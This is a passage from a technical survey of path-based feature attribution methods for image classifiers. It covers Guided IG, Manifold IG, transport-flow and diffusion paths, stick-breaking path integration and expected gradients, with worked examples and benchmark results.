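FRInGe, also from May 2026, lets the user specify a prediction instead of a baseline image. The path starts at the input and moves towards an image to which the model gives every class the same probability. Martino and Tschiatschek first plan a route through the predictions. They take the square root of each probability, which places every prediction on a sphere, and follow the shortest arc. With two classes, the route from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) passes through (0.72, 0.28) halfway. At each step, the method changes the image so that its prediction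 approaches the next one on the route, with limits on how much the prediction and the pixels may change. It also penalises rough pixel patterns. The attributions are the integrated gradients along the resulting sequence of images.

The path may end at an image without equal probabilities, and the attributions then sum to the difference in output between the input and that image. FRInGe did best on a version of the insertion score that also checks whether attribution sizes match changes in confidence, where its average was higher than those of methods from other papers on five of six networks. BlurIG scored better on ordinary insertion and deletion. Removing the penalty on rough patterns weakened FRInGe's results, so the geometry explains only part of the gain. FRInGe's attributions were less stable than IG's under small changes to the input on four of the six networks.

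Henry and colleagues' Self-Guided IG needs neither a baseline nor a target prediction. It assigns each pixel a random direction, up or down, and measures the model's confidence after a small step forwards and a small step backwards. It then moves the image whichever way lowers the confidence, and repeats this with new random directions until the confidence falls below 1 percent. The endpoint therefore depends on a random search rather than the user's choice. The final image is still recognisable to people, which makes it similar to an adversarial example.

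At each step, Self-Guided IG scales the gradients so that they sum to the drop in confidence. It does not use how far each pixel moved, so the attributions are not path integrals. The scaling makes the completeness gap always zero, as with IDGI, but it can also magnify noise. If two pixels have gradients of 5 and −4.99 and the confidence drops by 0.1, the scaled values are 50 and −49.9.

On ImageNet, Self-Guided IG scored between 0.01 lower and 0.07 higher than IG. On lung scans, its highest attribution fell on the marked nodule in 58 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent for IG. On baggage X-rays, the corresponding figures were 58 percent for Self-Guided IG and 23 percent for IG. Averaging over several random paths also gives a standard error for each pixel, but it covers only the randomness of the search.

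### Could the path avoid what it should explain?

The steep part of a model's output may be what a user wants to understand, since a classifier's decision happens where its output changes. A path designed to avoid steep regions cannot skip this change, because any path from a low output to a high one must cross the rise in between, and completeness requires the attributions to account for all of it. But the path determines which features change during the rise, and those features receive the attribution.

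In the worked example, Guided IG moved x₁ while x₂ was still zero, so x₁ received zero attribution, even though setting x₁ back to 0 at the input would halve the output from 2 to 1. The greedy rule moved x₁ early because its gradient was small at first. That small gradient came from the interaction between the two features and was not noisy.

The rule can even create instability. For F = x₁x₂ + 0.01x₂, Guided IG moves x₁ first and gives attributions of 0 and 1.01. For F = x₁x₂ + 0.01x₁, it moves x₂ first and gives 1.01 and 0. The two models never differ by more than 0.01 between baseline and input, but all the credit switches from one feature to the other. IG changes each attribution by only 0.01, and Guided IG with 20 anchors changes each by about 0.06.

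When the path depends on the model, the attributions are also no longer guaranteed to satisfy linearity. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron*, define a path method as one whose path depends on the baseline and the input but not on the model. For x₁x₂ alone, the two gradients are always equal, so Guided IG moves both features together and gives each 0.5. For x₂ alone, it gives 0 and 1. Linearity would require 0.5 and 1.5 for the sum of the two models, but Guided IG gave 0 and 2 in the worked example.

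Sundararajan and colleagues noted that each path yields a different attribution method. Guided IG's path depends on the model, so it in effect applies a different method to each model. If two networks get different attributions for the same image, the networks may respond differently to the features, or the attributions may differ only because the paths do. Computing both networks' attributions along both paths would help separate these explanations.

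Kapishnikov and colleagues reply that a path fixed in advance cannot adapt to the model's surface, so it can pass through anomalous regions. They note that Guided IG still satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. They also prove that it treats interchangeable features alike, since such features have equal gradients and move together along the path. They leave additivity, the part of linearity that Guided IG does not satisfy, for further study.

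Salek and Enguehard argue that a path shaped by the model can make its biases more visible, whereas a path that must stay near realistic data may smooth them over. Their point about realistic paths is fair, but it does not show that a path avoiding steep regions keeps biases visible. They did not test a model with a known bias, which would have checked this directly. Spectral IG avoids the problem with linearity because its path depends only on the input and the baseline. However, its paper cautions that the optimal order of its patterns does not guarantee faithful attributions.

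### A test with no change to explain

Kapishnikov and colleagues also devised a test that tries to isolate noise. They compute attributions from an image A to a random point B, from B to another random point C, and from C back to A, then add the three sets together. The model's output is the same at the start and end, so the attributions sum to zero across all pixels, but the total for an individual pixel may not be zero. They propose the average over all possible paths as the ground truth. This average is zero for every pixel because every closed path has a reverse that cancels it, so they count any nonzero value as error.

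Across 10,000 such loops on 200 ImageNet images, Guided IG's mean squared error was 5.2 times lower than IG's on MobileNet, 4.1 times lower on Inception and 3.6 times lower on ResNet. This is the most direct evidence that Guided IG removes something unwanted, because it does not depend on annotators or altered images.

But the test also counts legitimate interactions as error. For F = x₁x₂, the loop from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (1, 1) and back gives attributions of −0.5 and 0.5 under both IG and Guided IG, although the function is smooth. Smaller attributions also score better on the test, since halving all of IG's attributions would cut its error to a quarter. Dividing the error by the typical size of the attributions on the three separate legs would show how much of Guided IG's advantage comes from reducing noise relative to signal.

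## Paths taken from generative models

In Guided IG and Geodesic IG, the path depends on the classifier being explained. A generative model can supply the path instead. QUCE uses such a model only to penalise unlikely points, but Manifold IG and transport-flow attribution take the whole path from one.

### Manifold IG

Realistic photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and many researchers picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, integrate along this surface instead of cutting through the space around it. They take the surface to be the set of images that the decoder of a VAE, the type of autoencoder in QUCE, can produce. The method works as follows:

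1. Train a VAE on the images. The encoder compresses the 110,592 pixel values of an image into a code of 9,216 numbers, and the decoder g turns a code back into an image.
2. Encode the baseline and the input, and place further codes at equal distances on the straight line between the two.
3. Adjust the intermediate codes by gradient descent, for up to 300 rounds, to lower the energy (T/2) · Σₖ ‖g(zₖ₊₁) − g(zₖ)‖², where the path has T steps and zₖ is the code after step k.
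4. Decode the codes and integrate the classifier's gradient along the resulting images.

The energy is lowest when the decoded images are evenly spaced along the shortest route on the surface, so the result approximates a geodesic. The length of a step depends only on how much the decoded image changes, whereas in Geodesic IG it depends on the classifier's output.

For example, suppose all real data lie on a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the decoder turns a single number z into (cos z, sin z). With F = x₁x₂, the straight line between the endpoints gives attributions of −0.5 and 0.5, while the path along the circle gives −0.785 and 0.785. Both pairs sum to zero, the change in output, but only the path along the circle takes all its gradients at points that could be real data.

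With a real VAE this is less certain. The decoder produces an image for any code, and the energy measures only pixel distance, so it does not penalize shortcuts through unrealistic images. The VAE also could not reproduce the pure black baseline well, so Zaher and colleagues added black and white images to its training data. The training data then includes the endpoint, but it still has no counterpart for the images between black and a dog.

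*Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) raises another objection to Manifold IG, that its path is chosen without using the classifier and often crosses regions where the classifier's output is noisy and strongly curved. To make the path depend on the classifier, the paper applies Guided IG to the VAE's codes.

### Visual noise and attacks on attributions

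Zaher and colleagues tested their method on photographs of pets and flowers. Their evidence on visual noise is mainly example maps, which look cleaner than those from IG. In one example, the classifier's output rose sharply early on the straight line and then stayed flat, but rose gradually along the geodesic. A shorter flat stretch should reduce the spurious attribution that Miglani and colleagues measured in such stretches.

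They also measured maximum sensitivity and infidelity, both of which are better when lower. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the attributions when the input changes slightly. Infidelity is the squared error when the attributions are used to predict the effect of altering the input.

| Method | Sensitivity, pets | Sensitivity, flowers | Infidelity, pets | Infidelity, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
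| IG | 0.87 | 0.74 | 7.65 | 15.26 |
| BlurIG | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6.41 | 12.19 |
| IG averaged over noisy copies | 0.42 | 0.38 | 4.30 | 9.81 |
| Manifold IG | 0.17 | 0.21 | 1.86 | 3.46 |

Both measures depend on the scale of the attributions. The printed formula for infidelity multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, which makes sense only if the attributions are per unit of change. For F = 2x with x going from 0 to 3, the correct total attribution is 6. Multiplying it by 3 again gives 18, while the true change is 6, so the squared error is 144. With the attribution per unit, which is 2, the error is zero. Zaher and colleagues do not state whether they used total or per-unit attributions.

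The attack test altered each photograph slightly so that its IG map resembled that of another image while the classifier's output stayed almost the same. The test compared the maps before and after the attack using a structural similarity index, on which 1 means identical. Across three classifiers and both datasets, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 for IG and 0.71 to 0.91 for Manifold IG.

This is a large difference, but the attack targeted IG, and Zaher and colleagues acknowledge that a new attack could target their method. The path may also account for only part of the difference. Manifold IG starts by encoding the image with a VAE, which, as they point out, tends to remove small perturbations. Comparing the geodesic with a straight line between the two reconstructions, or between the two codes, would show how much the geodesic adds. Zaher and colleagues include the straight line between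 codes, which Jha and colleagues had proposed, only in the example maps, and in one of these its map looks similar to the geodesic's.

Another problem is that the decoded path ends at the VAE's reconstruction of the photograph. If the classifier scores the photograph at 0.95 and the reconstruction at 0.80, the attributions account for the 0.80. Zaher and colleagues reduced this mismatch by training their classifiers on reconstructions. Doing the same for an existing classifier would mean retraining it, and the attributions would then explain a different model.

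Martino and Tschiatschek later compared Manifold IG with other attribution methods. Their results are weak evidence about the original method because they used a 12-point path with at most three rounds of refinement and averaged gradients instead of computing the path integral.

### Separating the path from the division of credit

*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) treats attribution as two decisions: which path to take, and how to divide the change in output among the features along it. It proves that the second is already settled under certain assumptions.

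A feature's trace is the gradient for that feature times the feature's speed at each moment on the path. The paper assumes completeness, linearity and no dependence on how fast one traverses the path. It also assumes that a feature whose trace is always zero gets zero attribution, and that a feature's attribution depends only on its own trace. Suppose that in a second model, feature i has the same trace as in the original and every other trace is zero. The other features get zero attribution, so by completeness feature i gets the whole change in output, which equals the integral of its trace. Since feature i has the same trace in the original model, it must get the same attribution there. The usual path integral is therefore the only rule that satisfies these assumptions.

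The proof depends heavily on the assumption about traces. This assumption excludes Integrated Decision Gradients, for example, because that method also weights each feature's trace by the total change in output. The proof also requires that the second model exist, and it may not if the path crosses itself.

The paper chooses its path using optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible. The reference distribution is typically random noise, and the most efficient plan minimizes the average squared distance moved. Under suitable conditions, this plan matches each noise image with one real image and moves it there in a straight line.

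Suppose a single feature has a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in the data, and the reference is a standard normal distribution. The optimal transport plan moves a reference value x₀ to 10 + 2x₀. An input of 14 therefore has a baseline of 2, and the path is the straight line between them. The ideal form of the method is thus IG with a separate baseline for each input, determined by optimal transport.

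This baseline is an odd way to represent missing information, because anyone who knows the plan can recover the input from it exactly. The baseline value 2 is two standard deviations above the reference mean, just as the input value 14 is two standard deviations above the data mean. If the classifier cannot extract the input's information from the baseline, its output there could still be close to neutral.

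### Running a flow backwards

Nobody can compute the optimal plan for images, so the paper approximates it with a rectified flow, a neural network that gives a velocity for every point and time. To train the network, one draws a noise image and a real image, picks a random point on the line between them, and adjusts the network to predict the line's direction and length. Many of these lines pass close to each other in different directions, and the network learns their average velocity, so the flow's trajectories bend.

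A second round of training, called Reflow, straightens the paths. The first flow turns noise into generated images, and a new flow trains on these noise–image pairs. In a test with ten-dimensional normal distributions, where the optimal transport plan is known, the second round reduced the relative error in the velocity from 0.293 to 0.003. A third round made little difference. For other distributions, Reflow may not find the optimal plan.

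To explain an input, the method then works as follows:

1. Start at the input and run the flow backwards until it reaches the noise. The end point is the baseline.
2. Run the flow forwards from the baseline and store the points it passes through. Replace the last one with the actual input, since numerical errors may have shifted it.
3. At each stored point, multiply the classifier's gradient by the movement to the next point, and add up the products.

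On small photographs of birds, the relative completeness gap fell from 19.3 percent with 10 steps to 5.34 percent with 50, the default, and 1.34 percent with 200. This is roughly the decline expected from a Riemann sum. It confirms that the sum approaches the integral along the flow's path but doesn't show whether that path is a good one.

### From flow error to attribution error

The trained flow differs from the ideal one, and the paper bounds the effect on the attributions. Let ε be the largest error in the flow's velocity anywhere in the relevant region. Each attribution then differs from the ideal one by at most Cε, where

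C = B(Le^L + 1) + VGe^L

B is the largest norm of the classifier's gradient, and G is the maximum rate at which that gradient changes with position. V is the flow's maximum speed, and L is the maximum rate at which its velocity changes with position.

The proof follows both flows backwards from the same input. The velocity error pushes the two paths apart, and the gap can widen, but it never exceeds e^L · ε. The classifier's gradients at corresponding points therefore differ by at most Ge^L · ε and the velocities by at most (Le^L + 1)ε. Combining these differences gives the bound.

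The bound shows that the attributions converge as the flow improves, but it may be far too loose to use as an error bar. If B, G and V are all 1, C is about 6.4 for L = 1 and about 240,000 for L = 10. The bound also requires the classifier's gradient to change at a limited rate, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks. It limits only the distance to the ideal transport attribution, which may not describe the classifier well.

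The paper also compared earlier versions of a flow, saved during training, with the final one. The difference in velocity and the difference in attributions had a median correlation above 0.95. Some correlation is inevitable because both differences shrink to zero as the saved versions approach the final one.

### Stability across seeds

To test stability, the paper trained flows with three random seeds and compared the attribution maps they gave for the same images.

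| Measure | One round of training | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared speed (action) | 3,179 | 3,007 |
| Pixel variance across seeds | 0.0032 | 0.0010 |
| Structural similarity across seeds | 0.716 | 0.911 |
| Rank correlation across seeds | 0.662 | 0.882 |

The second round made the maps agree much more closely, although it lowered the action by only 5 percent. The paper attributes the improvement to the shape of the paths, but the baselines could also be responsible. It does not specify whether each second-round flow had its own first-round flow. If all three shared one, they learned from the same noise–image pairs and would produce similar baselines for that reason alone.

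The main image benchmarks used flows with only one round of training, so they don't show whether the more stable attributions are also more faithful. On CIFAR-10, deletion scores with black replacement pixels were 0.670 for IG, 0.456 for the transport flow and 0.444 for paths from a diffusion model. On face photographs, the three were almost equal, at 0.188, 0.184 and 0.175. The scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on faces.

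### Does the curve matter?

The flow changes the baseline as well as the path. To separate the two effects, the paper reports IG computed along a straight line between the flow's own endpoints, on a subset of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Deletion, black | Deletion, blurred | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG with its usual baseline | 0.1825 | 0.3866 | 0.4179 |
| Flow path | 0.1795 | 0.3134 | 0.4303 |
| Straight line, same endpoints as the flow | 0.1727 | 0.3010 | 0.4286 |

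The straight line has slightly better deletion scores and the flow path a slightly better insertion score. Most of the gain over ordinary IG therefore seems to come from the baseline, as it did for QUCE's path uncertainty. The flow's paths on CIFAR-10 were only 2.3 percent longer than straight lines. A path of that length can still deviate from the straight line by about a tenth of the distance between its endpoints, so similar scores were not guaranteed.

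Kavak and Wachinger tested this much more broadly, with three image datasets, two classifiers and two generators. The generators were PixelDiT, a flow model that works directly on pixels, and an older diffusion model with more strongly curved paths. They simplified the method in stages and compared the versions on nine measures, which gave 48 comparisons per generator for each change. The table shows how often the simpler version was significantly better, not significantly different, or significantly worse.

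| Change | PixelDiT: better / no difference / worse | Diffusion model: better / no difference / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Straighten the path but keep its endpoints | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Also exchange the baselines between images | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| Replace the generator's path with a straight line from random noise | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The curved paths from PixelDiT did about as well as straight ones, winning slightly more of the comparisons. But giving each image another image's baseline improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, classifier and generator. Matching inputs to baselines, in theory the main contribution of optimal transport, therefore had no visible benefit. One possible reason is that noise recovered from an image keeps traces of it.

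A single random noise image, used as the baseline without a generator, had an average deletion score of 0.127 and an insertion score of 0.347, compared with 0.136 and 0.335 for PixelDiT's paths and 0.264 and 0.277 for IG from black. The tests may favour noise baselines because they replaced removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is closer to the centre of the noise than to black. This doesn't affect the comparison with PixelDiT, whose baselines are also noise. Kavak and Wachinger did not test Manifold IG, so its geodesics could still be useful.

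### Diffusion IG

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. *Denoising Diffusion Path* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2024) used one to keep intermediate images closer to the training data. Kavak and Wachinger point out that the paper's published algorithm averages gradients without multiplying them by the distance moved. For F = x, the algorithm gives an attribution of 1 whatever the endpoints are, even if x moves only from 0 to ½ and F therefore changes by only ½.

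*Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (Kim, Lee and Choi, June 2026) uses a diffusion model to generate whole paths instead of single images. The training paths come from a stick-breaking process, which divides the distance each feature covers into random steps. With four steps, one feature might cover 10, 60, 20 and 10 percent of its distance and another 40, 10, 10 and 40 percent. After two steps, the first has covered 70 percent and the second 50 percent. The diffusion model learns to generate such paths in the compressed space of a VAE.

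Two additional networks steer the generation towards paths with properties the user wants. One predicts the insertion score minus the deletion score, and the method favours paths where this prediction is high. The method then averages the attributions over several paths. Users can change the guidance when they request an explanation, without retraining the diffusion model.

Kim and colleagues report that the method matches or outperforms existing path methods. Its insertion score minus its deletion score reached 0.637 on a dataset of pets and 0.430 on Mini-ImageNet. But the guidance network learned to predict essentially this difference, so a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a method without such guidance.

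The guidance doesn't seem to be the main cause of the high scores. According to Kavak and Wachinger's reading of the published results, switching it off preserved 96 to 99 percent of the best score in all six combinations of dataset and classifier. For one classifier on the pets dataset, the score fell only from 0.639 to 0.633. Choosing the single path that the guidance rated best did much worse than averaging over many paths. A separate measure correlates attributions with the effect of removing random sets of pixels. The method scored −0.0025 on it, no better than chance, and AGI and Guided IG did no better.

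Without guidance, a diffusion model trained on stick-breaking paths can at best reproduce the random process that generated them, which a few lines of code can run directly. Kavak and Wachinger ran the process directly from a single noise baseline, without a VAE. Averaging over 16 such paths gave a deletion score of 0.099 and an insertion score of 0.417. Averaging over straight lines from 16 different noise baselines, with the same number of gradients, gave 0.090 and 0.458.

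### Dependence on a second model

Attributions computed along a generated path depend on two trained models: the generative model and the model they are supposed to explain. In the test with three seeds, the maps for the same image differed because the flows differed. The rank correlation was 0.662 for one-round flows, so the choice of seed can noticeably change which pixels appear most important.

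Better agreement between seeds removes some of this arbitrariness, but it is not evidence that the attributions describe the classifier accurately. IG from a black image agrees perfectly across flow seeds because it doesn't use a flow. Flows trained on the same photographs can also share a bias. Suppose a classifier's output is x₁x₂, where x₁ is the presence of snow and x₂ the presence of a wolf, and both go from 0 to 1. The wolf gets all the credit if every flow brings in the snow first, and the snow gets it all if every flow brings in the wolf first, even though the classifier is the same and the seeds agree perfectly in both cases.

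*From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* acknowledges this dependence, warning that gaps or spurious correlations in what the flow has learned can produce misleading paths, and recommends checking the generator's quality. The paper's bound does not cover such biases, because a flow could match the ideal transport perfectly and still reproduce a spurious correlation in the data.

Even a perfect flow can take the path far from the data. In the earlier example with one feature, the values halfway along the optimal paths have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the data have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Half of these values are therefore at least 2.5 standard deviations below the data's mean. For images, a point halfway between noise and a photograph is typically a very noisy photograph. The paper does not claim that intermediate points resemble data, and its flow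 consistency error only measures whether a path follows the flow's velocities. Unless the classifier was trained on such noisy images, its gradients there may be as poorly constrained as they are on the line from a black image.

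## How much attributions vary across possible paths

Two paths with the same endpoints may give different attributions. For example, if F = x₁x₂, the gradient for each feature equals the current value of the other. On a path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) that changes x₁ first, the gradient for x₁ stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0. The gradient for x₂ is then 1 while x₂ changes, so the attributions are (0, 1). Changing x₂ first gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (½, ½).

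None of the three results contains an error, since the model has no noise, the integrals are exact, and each pair sums to 1. Suppose a bank approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record. Neither has any effect without the other, so there is no single answer to how much each contributed. The spread across paths reflects this ambiguity, and a more accurate calculation cannot remove that spread.

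### Where the spread comes from

For the function x₁x₂, the attribution to x₁ is ∫x₂ dx₁. This is the area under the path when x₁ is on the horizontal axis. The area is 0 if the path follows the bottom and right edges of the unit square, ½ if it follows the diagonal, and 1 if it follows the left and top edges. Other paths give every value in between.

The same idea works for any smooth function of two features. If one path lies above another, Green's theorem gives the difference between their attributions to x₁:

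A₁(upper path) − A₁(lower path) = ∬ ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ dx₁ dx₂

The integral covers the region between the paths. The mixed derivative measures how much the gradient for x₁ changes when x₂ changes, which is the interaction between the two features. Kavak and Wachinger derive the equivalent formula for any number of features. If the interaction is positive in one part of the region and negative in another, the two parts can cancel, so two paths can give the same attributions even when a third gives different ones.

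The spread also depends on which paths are allowed. A path that runs once around the edge of the square before going to (1, 1) shifts one unit of credit from one feature to the other, and each further lap shifts another, so the spread is unlimited if any path is allowed. Researchers often allow only monotone paths, on which each feature moves from its baseline value towards its final value and never back. For x₁x₂, this limits each attribution to between 0 and 1.

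Completeness, linearity and dummy do not determine which path to use, and *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) notes that the choice strongly affects the attributions. Its method moves in the directions with the largest gradients to concentrate the attributions on a few pixels. This is roughly the opposite of Guided IG, which moves features with small gradients first. For x₁x₂, a preference for concentrated attributions would rule out (½, ½) but would not decide between (0, 1) and (1, 0).

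### Stick-breaking Path Integration

Another option is to average over many paths. In *Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (2023), Jeon, Jeong and Choi start from the fact that a ReLU network is linear within each of a vast number of regions. In each region a path crosses, a feature's gradient is multiplied by the change in the feature's value, and the feature's attribution is the sum of these products. Different paths cross different regions, so their sums include different gradients.

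Attributions can vary this much even for a single ReLU unit. Let F = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), again with paths from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both partial derivatives are 0 until x₁ + x₂ reaches 1, and both are 1 after that. If x₁ changes first, F stays at 0 until x₂ starts to change, so x₂ receives the entire attribution. The three paths give the same attributions as they did for x₁x₂.

Stick-breaking Path Integration (SPI) generates random monotone paths as follows:

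1. For each feature, take a stick of length 1 that represents the distance from baseline to input. Break off a random share, then a random share of what remains, and so on.
2. Give each piece a random time between 0 and 1.
3. At time t, let the feature have covered the combined length of all pieces with times up to t. Each feature has its own stick, so some features run ahead of others.
4. Integrate the gradients along the resulting path.
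5. Repeat with new sticks, and average the attributions.

The size of the pieces depends on a concentration parameter κ. Each break removes a share drawn from a Beta(1, κ) distribution, which averages 1/(1 + κ). The first piece averages 9 percent of the stick with κ = 10 and 99 percent with κ = 0.01. At the halfway time, a feature has covered half its distance on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for κ = 10 and almost 0.5 for κ = 0.01.

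### From IG to Shapley values

At high concentration, the pieces are tiny and spread evenly over time, so all features advance together. Jeon and colleagues point out that the path then approaches the straight line and SPI approaches IG.

They do not state the opposite limit, but it follows from their construction. As κ approaches 0, the first piece takes up the whole stick, and each feature makes a single jump at a random time. The times are independent, so every order of the features is equally likely. Suppose the path crosses each jump in a straight line on which only that feature moves. By completeness, the feature then receives the entire change in output during its jump. Averaging over all n! orders gives

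SPIᵢ → (1/n!) · Σ [F(with feature i switched on) − F(just before)]

where the sum runs over the orders, and "switched on" means moved from the baseline value to the final value. This is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a payoff among cooperating players, with baseline values representing absent features. Sarpong and Commey describe path methods as the continuous analogue of Shapley averaging, and SPI's concentration parameter connects the two directly.

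The concentration parameter κ can change both the mean and the variance of attributions, as the following examples show. These calculations are also not from Jeon and colleagues. For x₁x₂, symmetry makes the mean attribution ½ at every κ, but the variance across paths is 1/(6(κ + 1)) + 1/(12(κ + 1)²), which falls as κ increases. For x₁²x₂, the mean attribution to x₁ rises with κ from the Shapley value of ½ to the IG value of ⅔.

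| Concentration κ | x₁x₂: standard deviation of x₁'s attribution across paths | x₁²x₂: mean attribution to x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Shapley) | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.583 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.652 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.665 |
| Infinite (IG) | 0 | 0.667 |

The model is the same in every row, so an interval across SPI paths describes the chosen distribution of paths as much as it describes the model. A user can make the interval as narrow as they like by raising κ.

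A real calculation on images would not reach the Shapley limit. With 100 steps and the 150,528 values of a standard colour image, about 1,500 values would jump together in each step, and they would share the credit for that step much as they do under IG.

### The mean map and the probability map

Jeon and colleagues produce two maps from the sampled paths. The first shows each pixel's mean attribution. The second, SPI-P, shows the probability that a pixel's attribution exceeds the cutoff for the top 5 percent of values in the mean map. To compute this probability, they assume that each pixel's attributions are normally distributed across paths.

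The assumption fails badly for x₁x₂ at low concentration. The attribution to x₁ is then either 0 or 1, with equal probability. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation (both ½) gives a 21 percent chance of exceeding 0.9, while the true figure is 50 percent. It also puts 32 percent of its probability on values below 0 or above 1, which no monotone path can produce. The assumption may be more reasonable for a pixel that interacts weakly with thousands of others, because many small effects tend to add up to a normal distribution. But it is also unnecessary, since one could simply count how many sampled paths exceed the threshold. (The printed formula for the standard deviation lacks a square root, so it actually gives the variance.)

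SPI-P has two other peculiarities. First, under a normal distribution, a pixel has more than a 50 percent chance of exceeding the threshold only if its mean does. By construction, 5 percent of the pixels in every image meet this condition, even if the image contains nothing important. Second, for all other pixels, instability raises the probability of exceeding the threshold. With a threshold of 1, a pixel with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has almost no chance of exceeding it, but a pixel with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has a 16 percent chance.

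Low concentration also affects the pictures. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, lowering κ reduced the noise on the object, but a checkered pattern appeared in the background, and SPI-P gave parts of the background a high probability. One possible cause is that low concentration creates strange intermediate images. Halfway along such a path from black, about half the colour values are at full strength and the rest are still zero, in a random arrangement. Averaging removes only what differs between paths, so if the network reacts similarly to all such images, the reaction would remain in the average, and the agreement across paths would make an artefact look certain.

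### Does averaging over paths help?

Jeon and colleagues tested SPI on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. These were their results in 2023:

| Score | Network | IG | Guided IG | FullGrad | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | VGG-16 | 0.096 | 0.110 | 0.415 | 0.443 |
| Insertion | Inception-v3 | 0.243 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.704 |
| Insertion | ResNet-18 | 0.158 | 0.185 | 0.448 | 0.515 |
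| Deletion | VGG-16 | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.019 |
| Deletion | Inception-v3 | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.175 | 0.051 |
| Deletion | ResNet-18 | 0.038 | 0.020 | 0.131 | 0.018 |

SPI has the best score in every row, but the size of its lead on insertion is less informative. FullGrad, which adds the gradients of the network's bias terms and follows no path, comes close to SPI's insertion score on VGG-16, even though its deletion scores are much worse than IG's. Insertion starts from a blurred image and may give smooth maps higher scores for that reason alone.

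They also retrained the network after removing the highest-ranked pixels from every image, so that the altered images would no longer be unfamiliar to it. On CIFAR-10, removing 10 percent of the pixels lowered accuracy to 39.7 percent with IG's ranking and 31.0 percent with SPI's. Lower accuracy is better here because it means the removed pixels were more useful for classification. However, the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained one.

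Besides deletion and insertion, Kavak and Wachinger used faithfulness correlation and class similarity to compare averaging over random paths with averaging over noise baselines. Faithfulness correlation tests whether the attributions for a random set of pixels predict the effect of removing those pixels. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for another class, and a lower score is better because different classes should have different explanations.

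| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Faithfulness correlation | Class similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 straight line, 100 steps | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| 9 random paths from one baseline, 11 steps each | 0.114 | 0.398 | 0.052 | 0.613 |
| 16 random paths from one baseline, 100 steps each | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| 16 straight lines from different baselines, 100 steps each | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

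The methods in the first two rows use almost the same number of gradients. With that many, random paths improved the ranking of pixels but did worse on both other measures. With 16 times as many, averaging over baselines was significantly better than averaging over paths in 40 of 48 tests and significantly worse in one. Kavak and Wachinger used κ = 1, but Jeon and colleagues got their best results with κ = 10, so a better choice of κ might have narrowed the gap.

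A linear model suggests why baselines matter so much in this comparison. Its attributions are wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight, so random noise in the baseline value x′ᵢ directly changes the attribution. All paths from that baseline give the same attribution, so averaging over paths doesn't reduce the noise. Averaging over 16 independent baselines cuts its variance to one sixteenth.

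### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), draws its baselines from the training data:

EGᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))]

Each sample in expected gradients uses a random training example x′ as the baseline and a random position α on the line from x′ to the input. The attributions sum to F(x) minus the average output over all baselines. For example, take F(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), with the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) equally likely. Integrated gradients (IG) gives (½, ½) from the first baseline and (0, 1) from the second, so expected gradients gives their average, (¼, ¾).

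The spread of the individual samples is larger than the disagreement between baselines, because it also includes gradient variation along each line. If (0, 0) is the only baseline, the samples for x₁ still range from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.29, although the exact attribution is ½. Measuring disagreement between baselines requires computing a full integral for each baseline and comparing the results.

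Sampling error can also make the attributions look unstable. On three tabular datasets, Murphy and Shrestha measured the largest relative change in the attributions under small changes to the input. On bike-rental data, this change was 38.4 for expected gradients with 64 samples and 6.4 for IG. Part of this difference probably comes from drawing new samples each time the attributions are computed, in which case reusing the same samples would reduce it.

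On images, the benefit seems to depend on IG's baseline. In Kavak and Wachinger's tests, where IG started from black, expected gradients improved the average deletion score from 0.264 to 0.174 and the insertion score from 0.277 to 0.372. When Murphy and Shrestha started IG from an image of average colour, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

### Local Path Integration

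In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues choose baselines that the model treats similarly to the input. They motivate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1 and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. From a baseline of zero, IG gives (2.5, 3.5) at the input (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4). They consider the first result misleading because x₁ has three times the weight of x₂ at both inputs. But IG accounts for the whole rise in output from 0 to 6, and x₂ contributed more to that rise.

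They solve this by placing the baseline in the same linear region as the input. That alone does not guarantee attributions in a ratio of 3 to 1, because they also depend on how far each feature is from its baseline value. For example, with the baseline (1.4, 1.2), the attributions at (1.5, 1.5) are both 0.3.

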